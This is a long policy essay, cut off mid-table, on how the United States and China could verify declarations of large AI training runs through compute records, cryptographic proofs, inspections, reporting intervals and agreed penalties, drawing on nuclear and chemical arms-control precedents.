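A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Ben, who is colour-blind. Ben hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Anna would have to guess and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. 20 correct answers therefore convince Ben that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

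Cryptographers can prove that a calculation was done correctly while keeping some of its inputs secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this idea to trained language models. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights and proves that those weights produce a certain score on a known set of texts. An auditor can confirm the score without learning anything else about the weights.

The proof hides only what the developer leaves out of the statement being proved. In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor also sees the model's declared architecture, which many laboratories would consider secret. A correct score doesn't show how much compute the training used, and a warning regime needs that information.

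The other obstacle to zero-knowledge proofs is the chip time they take. Proving a reply with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing it. At that ratio, proving the 25-day training run in the monthly accounts would occupy 100,000 chips for about three years. Proving only a small random sample of the steps would take far less chip time, but the ratio could be higher for training than for inference. The *System Overview* keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice until they mature.

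Cryptographic proofs could be useful much sooner for simple sums. Fifty sites could each hash an exact monthly figure, and the national authority could prove that the hidden figures add up to the total it reported. That proof would involve fifty additions instead of 10^26 operations, and it would remove the rounding loophole.

A proof of this kind cannot show that the fifty figures were true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines claims that depend on something outside the calculation, such as a doctor's judgement, and cites earlier work showing that short proofs of such claims are limited even when nothing has to be kept private. A compute treaty depends on similar outside inputs, because someone still has to count the chips and read the meters.

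### Retention limits and treaty rules

A treaty could require the verification body to delete detailed records once it has checked them. The operator would keep the originals for five years and the body would keep only the hashes, so an investigator could still reopen an old case. Deletion would reduce what a thief could steal from the body in a single break-in, but the body could not prove that it had kept no copy.

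Deletion would also achieve little if the body had already shared the information. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, including inspection results, unfiltered. The IAEA's standard agreement, by contrast, requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

A good reason to share everything, though, is that each government wants to judge the evidence itself rather than rely on an international official's summary. A body that filters evidence protects secrets better, but both governments have to trust it more.

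The United States and China have both accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex. Under it, the secretariat may request only the minimum information it needs, and only staff who need that information for their work may see it. Inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that will do the job, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If a state accuses the secretariat of a leak, a special commission hears the dispute. The Director-General can lift a staff member's immunity so that a national court can try the case, but the organisation itself is not liable.

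Most of this would suit a compute treaty, but the annex mainly guards against careless or disloyal staff. It also requires the secretariat to routinely share each state's declarations with the other members, and no rule can stop a member's analysts from drawing conclusions from what they lawfully receive.

### Testing whether a design is filterable

Daley's filterability requirement lets engineers test a promise to ignore unrelated information. Designers must first state which rival they are defending against and what each channel could reveal besides compliance. They then test for leaks, including those from repeated questions and from combining the data with other sources. The monitored party must also be able to check what the verification body collected, kept and passed on. Amodo calls a similar aim "structured transparency", in which the parties agree on a few narrow claims and withhold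 everything else.

*TUPLE-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI models that make decisions, suggests how such a test could work. It builds pairs of fictional cases that have the same permitted answer but different secrets. For a treaty, testers could write two versions of a month's records for one cluster, neither containing an undeclared run. In one version the laboratory is preparing a project for an intelligence agency, and in the other it is serving ordinary customers. Analysts would try to tell which was which, using only what the verification body receives and whatever a rival could find elsewhere. If they were guessing, they would get more than 550 of 1,000 pairs right in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

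A small leak can matter if it recurs. Suppose analysts can guess a secret correctly 55% of the time from a single hourly report. A month contains 720 reports. If the errors are independent and the secret stays the same, the majority guess would be right more than 99% of the time. The testers therefore need to examine long series as well as single reports. They should also examine refusals, since *TUPLE-Bench* found that a model can leak protected information even when it withholds an answer.

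Such tests can prove that a design leaks but not that it is safe. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* explains that even when an attack fails, someone may still find a better one. It also cautions that attestation can show that the agreed program ran but not that the program disclosed the right things.

The monitored party's own checks have a similar gap. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes the name "Glass Perimeter" for a set of optical splitters that lets both sides see what data leave a building. An operator could use it to confirm what the verification body collected, but not to find out what a foreign intelligence agency later did with its copy of the data.

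Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says this work does not show that leakage could be filtered out across a whole regime facing a hostile state.

### Could enough stay hidden from a rival state?

Daley concludes that filterability against such an adversary "remains conjecture". *Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful, even though it assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that the rules will cover them. It expects workable compromises between transparency and security for most of the agreements it examines, and thinks that about five years of serious effort could make rules for data centers verifiable.

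Baker and colleagues are also fairly optimistic, having found a plausible way to address every practical difficulty they identified. But they warn that verification without proper restraint could compromise sensitive information, and that much of the technology still has to be built and tested.

Part of the disagreement is about which secrets matter. The hopeful proposals concentrate on keeping weights, code and data from a rival, and optimism about protecting those is reasonably justified. The *System Overview* assumes that the verifier is a hostile government working with its own companies to steal them. They would have to get past several barriers without being caught even once, and getting caught could wreck the agreement.

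That deterrent does not work against inference, because an analyst who studies lawful reports at home breaks no rule and leaves no trace. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable, and that no treaty can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. A state that joins should assume that its rival will learn roughly how much compute it has, how quickly it is adding more and when its laboratories are busiest. Satellite images and chip sales already reveal some of this, and they reveal more about the United States than about China, so China would probably give up more secrecy by joining.

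## Would the warning come in time, and what would follow?

Rounding totals or delaying logs protects secrets but slows detection, and a warning regime has little time to spare. If the verification body finds an undeclared run only after the laboratory has trained and copied the model, it has produced "information, not a warning", in Daley's words. A trained model is a file, so shutting down the cluster the next morning achieves little if another site already has a copy. Even an interrupted run leaves checkpoints, so the laboratory could resume from the last one elsewhere.

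### How many days would be left?

The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier examples reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. A monthly report would arrive on day 30, a day too late. Suppose instead that the operator reports weekly and the body's software raises an alert once an undeclared run reaches a quarter of the threshold. The run passes that level a few hours after the first report, so the alert appears with the second one, on day 14, about 15 days before the run reaches the full threshold.

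The same schedule fails at the largest sites of late 2026, which have more than a million H100-equivalents. The table assumes that a run uses the whole cluster and starts just after a report.

| Chips | Threshold | Reports | Run reaches threshold | Alert appears | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^26 | Monthly | Day 29 | Day 30 | None |
| 100,000 | 10^26 | Weekly | Day 29 | Day 14 | 15 days |
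| 100,000 | 10^26 | Daily | Day 29 | Day 8 | 21 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10^26 | Weekly | Day 3 | Day 7 | None |
| 1,000,000 | 10^26 | Hourly | Hour 69 | Hour 18 | 51 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 10^25 | Hourly | Hour 7 | Hour 2 | 5 hours |

Reporting more often can lengthen the warning, but if the alert comes at a quarter of the threshold, the most it can give is the time needed for the remaining three-quarters of the run, which is 52 hours on a million chips. At these sites, a state can give two weeks' notice of a 10^26-operation run only by declaring it before it starts. An honest state could easily give that much notice, as Washington and Moscow agreed to do for major bomber exercises.

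A larger hidden run would leave more time to respond. A run the size of Grok 4's (5×10^26 operations) would take a million chips about two weeks, and daily reports would reveal it after the first day.

To get more warning of smaller hidden runs, a treaty would have to lengthen the time a state needs to succeed once it starts breaking the rules, which arms-control specialists call breakout time. Scher and colleagues concede that breakout could be quick while AI chips exist, and estimate that it might take a decade or more if states dismantled the chips and their supply chain. A warning regime can't go that far, but it could limit how many chips an operator may link without registering a run. A group of 20,000 chips needs about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. Joining several groups would require rewiring, which cameras might reveal before training began. Honest operators would lose some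 flexibility, and the limit would have to tighten over time, like other limits on connections between chips.

The early alert would also flag a lot of innocent work. In a month, a million chips could complete about 40 runs of 2.5×10^25 operations, none of which would need to be declared under a 10^26 threshold. The alert therefore has to be a routine question to the operator rather than an accusation.

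These timings also assume that the records show the work as training. If the laboratory had labelled it as inference, the alert would have to wait until a random challenge failed and the body had ruled out an innocent explanation.

### What would count as detection in time?

The IAEA's standard agreement aims at "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and the agency has set figures for both. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The detection goals are one month for material that is nearly ready for a weapon, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

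The goals only roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that converting plutonium metal would take only seven to ten days, so a state could finish well within the one-month goal. Governments have accepted that gap for decades, although few of the states under full safeguards hold much separated plutonium.

For compute, the significant quantity would be the number of undeclared operations that the body must be able to detect, such as 10^26. The detection goal would depend on how quickly the chips could perform them. If 29,000 H100s went missing, they would need 100 days to perform 10^26 operations, so monthly inventory checks would be frequent enough. For clusters in use, a treaty could require a report every tenth of the time the cluster needs to reach the threshold. For a 10^26 threshold, the interval would be about three days for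 100,000 chips and seven hours for a million. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would reduce it to about seven hours for 100,000 chips and 42 minutes for a million.

The compute needed for a given capability changes much faster than the amount of plutonium in a bomb. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which it falls to a third of its previous level each year. Epoch AI's figures imply that the computing capacity of the largest site more than triples in the same period. If both trends continued, the time that the largest site needs to train a model of given ability would shrink about tenfold a year. A treaty should therefore set its reporting intervals by formula, so that they shorten as training gets faster.

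### Who would run the verification body?

The jointly governed secretariat in Daley's reference case would be unusual for a two-country treaty. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. The parties inspected each other in 95% of the two-country cases, while treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors nearly half the time. Two countries can often manage without a secretariat. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

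A secretariat has two advantages for compute. Governments find it harder to dismiss its findings as politically motivated, and institutions in the database used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Brazil and Argentina provide a good two-country precedent with ABACC, the joint nuclear agency they have run since 1991, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones.

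Scher and colleagues offer the most detailed design for an AI treaty. The United States and China would form an executive council that acts only by consensus, and either could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. The council would appoint a director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them. The technical body would have divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and collecting information from national intelligence agencies. It would also have divisions for controlling research and approving training methods, which a warning regime could drop.

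A compute body would still need a 24-hour duty desk and inspectors who understand AI training. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors, and a compute body might not need many more, but they would be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at AI companies. They also say the OPCW has lost expertise because it limits employment to seven years. A compute body could borrow engineers from the companies, but they would be inspecting their former colleagues or competitors.

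Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a broader International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. Monitoring would start with companies' published documents, then add remote cryptographic checks and eventually audits of data centers. Belfield's agency would examine firms and clusters directly, whereas Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify whole jurisdictions. Direct monitoring suits a warning regime better, because Washington could not tell from a certificate that China has good rules what one cluster is doing this week. But Belfield expected the most capable models to take months to train, and an agency that left audits until last would be too slow for today's largest sites.

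Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that constraints on frontier AI can be verified, reported on and independently audited. For a warning regime, the audit would have to happen during training. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, proposes an international standards body modelled on those of global finance. Such a body could settle how to count operations and format records before any treaty exists, but it couldn't warn of a hidden run.

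### From an alert to an inspection

A discrepancy in the records that the body receives could go through these steps:

1. Software raises an alert because an undeclared run has reached a quarter of the threshold, a country has too many unexplained chip-hours, hashes have stopped arriving, or a challenge has failed.
2. The duty desk sends a question to the monitored party's national authority and a copy to the other government.
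3. The authority sends an explanation, further records or a late declaration.
4. The body tests the answer, if necessary by replaying some of the work. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests neutral data centers in several jurisdictions, so that more than one can check a serious red flag.
5. If doubts remain, inspectors visit the site.
6. The body reports what it found, and the two governments decide what to do.

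The time limits matter as much as the steps. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues would require the state to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days, and suspect even this may be too slow. In the example of 100,000 chips with weekly reports, the alert appears on day 14 and the answer arrives by day 19. If the council immediately orders an inspection and the state grants access within 24 hours, as the draft requires, inspectors enter on day 20 with about nine days left.

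At a site with a million chips, the 36 hours allowed for an acknowledgement would use up most of the 51 hours available. A national authority would have to answer these sites within an hour or two, and inspectors would have to be there already. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Only a handful of computing sites are large enough to need resident inspectors too.

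### Managed access and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. It must let the team into the site as soon as possible, and no later than 108 hours after the team arrives in the country. Until then, inspectors can watch the site's exits and check departing vehicles. The inspection may last up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

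Inside the site, the host and the inspectors negotiate managed access. The host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, limit what the chemical tests can reveal, or restrict inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern by other means.

One of the permitted protections is to log off computer systems, which makes sense at a chemical plant but could destroy the evidence at a data center. A compute treaty would instead have to require the operator to keep the chips' memory and saved checkpoints intact from the moment of notice. Inspectors could then choose racks at random, compare serial numbers and wiring with the records, and have the operator hash the memory contents to check against a later replay. They could do most of this without seeing any model weights or customer data.

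The chemical weapons timetable is also too slow. If the alert came on day 14, the accused state took all ten days to answer, and inspectors then gave 12 hours' notice and waited 108 hours for access, they would enter on day 29, just as the run reached 10^26 operations. A state may demand a chemical challenge inspection without waiting for clarification, and a compute treaty should allow the same.

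Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, and only a three-quarters majority can do so. Scher and colleagues reverse this by requiring consensus for each inspection. With only two members on the council, the accused government could block an inspection of its own site. It could also reject individual inspectors, because both sides must approve the team.

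New START is a better model. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, which the other had agreed in advance to accept. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, or one every 18 days on average, so a compute body would have to settle most alerts remotely.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, even though several accused Syria of chemical attacks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator. In a US-China treaty, the possible violator would itself be a great power. They therefore propose that anomalies in the compute data trigger an inspection automatically, so that nobody has to make an accusation. A cheat who knew the trigger could try to stay below it, which is a good reason to keep some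 random inspections as well.

### What would follow a breach?

Arms-control history supports Daley's advice to agree on consequences in advance, because improvised responses can take years. Wasil and colleagues note that the discovery of Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 led to sanctions and, thirteen years later, a deal that the United States then abandoned. In April 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights over chemical attacks in March 2017 that investigators had blamed on its air force.

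For compute, the steps might be:

| Finding | Consequence | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing records | More challenges and more frequent reports from that site | The body, automatically |
| A gap that the operator can't explain | Managed access, then resident inspectors for a year | The body, automatically |
| An undeclared run still under way | A pause until the state declares the run and monitoring begins | The monitored party, within a day |
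| A hidden run that has finished | Loss of market access for an agreed period | The other government |

A government that wants to pause a run can act quickly. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, about a day after officials began responding to a reported security flaw. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut both models down for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days. Rasser considers such orders too blunt and wants a standing agency with proportionate remedies. That order applied to finished models, and pausing a training run would disrupt fewer people because no customer is using the model yet.

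Under a warning regime, a state that hides a run can correct the violation by declaring it late. If late declaration brought no penalty, a state would lose nothing by hiding every run. Suppose a successful surprise is worth V to the state, the penalty is a loss of C, and the chance of discovery is p. If discovery always comes early enough to spoil the surprise, the state expects to gain from hiding a run whenever (1 − p)V is greater than pC. To deter cheating, the penalty would then have to be at least 2.3 times the value of the surprise with a 30% chance of discovery, or 0.4 times with a 71% chance. If discovery always comes too late, penalties can still deter cheating, but the minimums rise to 3.3 and 1.4 times because the state keeps the benefit of the surprise.

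Market access is probably not worth that much. Washington already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has less to withdraw. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, suggests that the United States threaten to throttle trade to bring China into a mutual agreement on the pace of AI, and a similar threat might help enforce a warning treaty. Other countries could add pressure. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, make access to their combined markets depend on agreed safety requirements. These countries could also require compliance with a warning treaty.

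The injured state might also suspend its own reports. That would deny information to the violator but would probably end the violator's reporting too. The United States withheld its own data after Russia stopped implementing New START, but the missile-launch notices apparently continued. A compute treaty could likewise let a state suspend detailed records but require it to keep making declarations.

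Many findings will be ambiguous. Suppose 5,000 chips produce no records for two weeks, and the operator blames a storage failure. The chips could have performed 2.4×10^24 operations in that time, about a quarter of a 10^25 threshold. Inspectors find broken drives, but these don't show what the chips were doing. The body could count the missing operations toward the country's unexplained total, so that repeated accidents would eventually trigger an inspection. It could also require the chips to stay idle while it investigates. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, idling 5,000 chips for a week would cost $1.7 million. The body could afford to reimburse an honest operator, but a hostile government could abuse the procedure to slow its rival.

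Someone still has to decide whether the explanation is good enough, and Daley points out that cryptography can't choose a trusted judge. The IAEA's board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China both have vetoes there. The monitoring body could at least publish its measurements and error rates separately from any verdict, and let each government draw its own conclusion.

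### What could a warned state do in two weeks?

Two weeks would not be enough to catch up in technology. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and two weeks is less than a tenth of that. A government with a million-chip site could complete its own run of 10^26 operations in that time, but the regime is meant to prevent that kind of emergency scramble, and more compute would not give the government the methods it lacks.

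Defensive measures are more realistic. If the new model might be good at hacking, the government could repair known flaws in power and banking systems, limit outside access to them, and tighten security at its own laboratories. It could also brief allies and ask the other government what the model is for and when it will be released. The government could do all of this without knowing for certain what the model will be able to do.

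Regular notices of declared runs would probably calm governments, since each would learn what a normal month looks like. The notices have to reach the right people, though. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the alarm passed.

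An alert about an undeclared run is more dangerous because the government receiving it has little time to act. If it believes the finished model would give its rival a lasting advantage, it may attempt sabotage during the two weeks when that might still work, rather than wait for inspectors. Even an honestly declared run could tempt it to attempt sabotage.

The treaty could reduce that temptation by forbidding interference with declared runs and the sites that host them. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992. Protecting only declared runs would also give states a reason to declare them.

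## Would the United States and China accept such a regime?

The United States and China would join a treaty only if each expected to be better off inside it. Daley thinks this is plausible if small leads don't last and a government would lose more by being surprised than it could gain by concealment. A simple game shows how much their choice depends on whether a lead would last.

### Why the leader might refuse

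Suppose each government either gives honest warning of its large runs or conceals them. A government gains g by concealing its own runs and loses s, through wrong guesses and crash programmes, when its rival conceals. If leads fade quickly, g is small. The table below uses invented numbers, with g at 1 and s at 3 for both countries, and lists the American result first.

| If leads fade quickly | China warns | China conceals |
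|---|---|---|
| US warns | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| US conceals | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Both countries do better if both warn than if both conceal, so a government whose s is greater than its g should want the treaty. Each could still gain 1 by cheating, whatever the other did, so the treaty needs records that show whether each country is keeping its promise to warn.

Now suppose that whoever first builds some very powerful model wins a lasting advantage, and that each country loses whatever the other gains by secrecy. The United States is ahead, so let its secrecy be worth 6 and China's 3.

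| If a lead could be decisive | China warns | China conceals |
|---|---|---|
| US warns | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
| US conceals | 6, −6 | 3, −3 |

The United States now gets 3 if both conceal and 0 if both warn, so it stays out. Better verification would not help, because even a treaty that worked perfectly would leave the United States worse off, though China would welcome it. The bargain becomes possible again only if secrecy also harms both countries. If a race between two secretive programmes brought a risk of accidents that lowered each country's payoff by 4, mutual concealment would be worth −1 to the United States and −7 to China, and both would prefer mutual warning.

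The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more formal model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The model's two players decide whether to pause development, a bigger step than giving warning. In one of the four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut.

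American leaders talk as if a lead in AI would be decisive. The New Indian Express quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that nothing else would matter if China led. Even Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants the industry to slow down so that safety work can catch up with capabilities, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and says nobody had a clear answer.

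A government that believes a lead in AI would be decisive will put a high value on concealment, even if that belief is wrong. Bauschard (2026) questions the belief in *The Race to What?*, arguing that nobody has shown how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, given that manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

### What the compute gap does to the bargain

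China might want the warnings but still refuse to hand over the records behind them, so its position is more complicated than it is in the game.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that how much power the computers could draw and how many chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site, has about 14 times as much computing power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

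Identical rules would give Washington and Beijing very different amounts of warning. At 40% of full speed, Horinger would take about 36 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations, and Colossus 2 would take less than three. With weekly reports and an alert at a quarter of the threshold, Washington would learn of a hidden run at Horinger about three weeks before it reached 10^26. Even with hourly reports, Beijing would get less than two days' notice of a hidden run at Colossus 2.

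China would also reveal a weakness by giving an honest inventory. Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and American officials would learn which end was closer to the truth. Those officials also decide which chips to keep out of China. The newest US restriction, on renting chips abroad, took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A treaty could forbid the use of inventory data for export controls, but China could not check whether American officials had used it when they drafted the next rule.

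The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Chinese officials already object to measures that might restrict their country's ability to catch up. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. That complaint is weaker against a warning treaty than against a pause, because a warning treaty sets no ceiling. But Kimmel, drawing on experience as a US diplomat, suggests in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Beijing may see even a deal on declaring compute as covert containment. Kimmel compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity rather than negotiating from behind. According to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal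 With China*, an American who praised US-Soviet nuclear coordination at a meeting in Beijing was told that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

### Three inspections or seven

Even if both governments wanted a treaty, they would still have to agree on how much checking was enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, neither number came from seismologists. Each government had judged how much doubt it could accept, knowing that inspectors might also be spies. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that August did not ban underground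 tests.

Suppose ten tremors a year had looked suspicious and one was a secret test. Three random visits would have had a 30% chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 70% chance. A scientist could calculate those odds but could not say whether 30% was enough, because that depended on what the test was worth to the cheat, what the cheat would lose if caught, and what else the inspectors might see.

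Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. One dispute was over cavity decoupling, which means muffling a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In 1966 a salt cavity in Mississippi weakened the seismic signal from an American test about seventyfold. But a country that wanted to cheat this way would also have had to find suitable rock, dig in secret and contain the radioactive gas. Opponents of a test ban assumed that all this was feasible and treated any remaining chance of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

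Nobody can say confidently how likely inspectors are to find an unregistered data center. A senator who disliked the treaty could demand proof that no such site existed, and no monitoring system could supply it. Daley expects some demands of this kind to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". If all 100 US senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. A president could avoid that vote with an executive agreement, but Congress would still have to pass the record-keeping law.

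*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) similarly concludes from the nuclear record that technology limited what inspectors could do, but the main obstacles were political. It advises against designing verification around the worst case, which is sensible but hard for officials who would be blamed if the worst case happened.

### Must suspicion feed on itself?

Daley's central claim is that fear of spying and doubt about compliance can reinforce each other. When a government that fears spying withholds some data, its rival grows more doubtful, and the rival's politicians and security agencies use that doubt to demand more access. This makes the first government more afraid of spying and more guarded. Better AI speeds up the cycle because it lets analysts infer more from each record, so a technically stronger monitoring system can leave less room for agreement.

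Whether the talks collapse depends on how strongly each side reacts. If negotiators begin with ten disputed records and each round of argument produces half as many new disputes as the last (10, 5, 2.5, ...), the total never passes 20 and a settlement is possible. If each round instead produces 20% more disputes than the last (10, 12, 14.4, ...), the total keeps growing until one side leaves the talks.

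Negotiators can limit the reactions by choosing methods that add assurance without much exposure, such as a cryptographic proof that fifty hidden figures add up to the reported total. They can also insist that whoever demands access must grant it. During the 1987 talks on intermediate-range missiles, Washington called for inspections almost anywhere in the Soviet Union at short notice. When Moscow accepted the idea, American agencies and contractors faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors in their plants, and Washington reduced its demand. The resulting treaty still allowed very intrusive inspections at agreed sites.

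Reciprocity restrains a government less if it believes its rival will hide the important sites anyway. Compute also changes faster than missiles. The two governments would need to revisit the threshold each time training became more efficient, and what the records reveal each time analysis improved. So the spiral Daley fears is avoidable, but it would have many more chances to start under a compute treaty than under a missile treaty.

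### Joint trials and their precedents

Daley proposes remedies to slow the spiral. The two sides would agree in advance on threat models, which state who might cheat, with what resources and by what methods. Testers would then try to evade the checks. They would disclose who had paid for the work, let others repeat it, and report how uncertain the results were. Anyone who wanted more access would have to cite a test rather than a hypothetical. A panel that both governments trusted could examine the most sensitive methods and release only its conclusions, so that the tests did not teach others how to cheat.

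In a simple trial, one team might hide a training run on a cluster of 1,000 borrowed chips while another tried to find it using only the records the treaty would provide. A third team could try to extract secrets from the same records. If the searchers found 80 of 100 hidden runs, the true detection rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%. Hostile politicians could still call that rate inadequate, but they would be arguing about a measured figure.

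Daley offers the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. Starting in 1976, its seismologists, from both sides of the Cold War, developed ways to detect underground nuclear tests and tried them in worldwide data exchanges, long before their governments agreed to a ban. Negotiators later built much of this work into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

But the group took two decades and worked within existing arms-control institutions. If the largest AI training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will grow about 3,000-fold in five years. Despite the group's good science, the US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, partly over doubts about verification, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

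The Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, which Panda also discusses, are a more encouraging model. American and Soviet scientists measured one nuclear explosion at each other's test site, and less than two years later their governments signed new verification rules for a treaty that had been pending since 1974. But those governments had already decided that they wanted the treaty, and no government has yet said that it wants compute records.

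Rivals could probably run such trials without revealing much. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues compared research areas by whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm, and judged verification mechanisms to be among the more suitable (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025).

Some groundwork has begun outside government. In November 2026, Chinese, American and other scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which discusses how to turn broad aims into claims that somebody can check, and how to organise research that both countries would trust. It divides verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and says that these vary in maturity and need more testing, with officials and industry involved.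 The scholars' agreement on this agenda is useful evidence that the subject is open for discussion, though it commits neither government to anything.

### Where the diplomacy stands

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That single sentence took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says this was mainly because general diplomats and White House officials staffed them, without agencies that had both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them.

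Trump and Xi revived the idea in May 2026. In September, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, and the presidents then agreed to set up a channel. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the channel was not yet working and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

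The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 added little that anyone could check. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, he also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained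 how anyone would monitor compliance.

A warning regime would ask for far more than any of this.

| Step | What each government would tell the other | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
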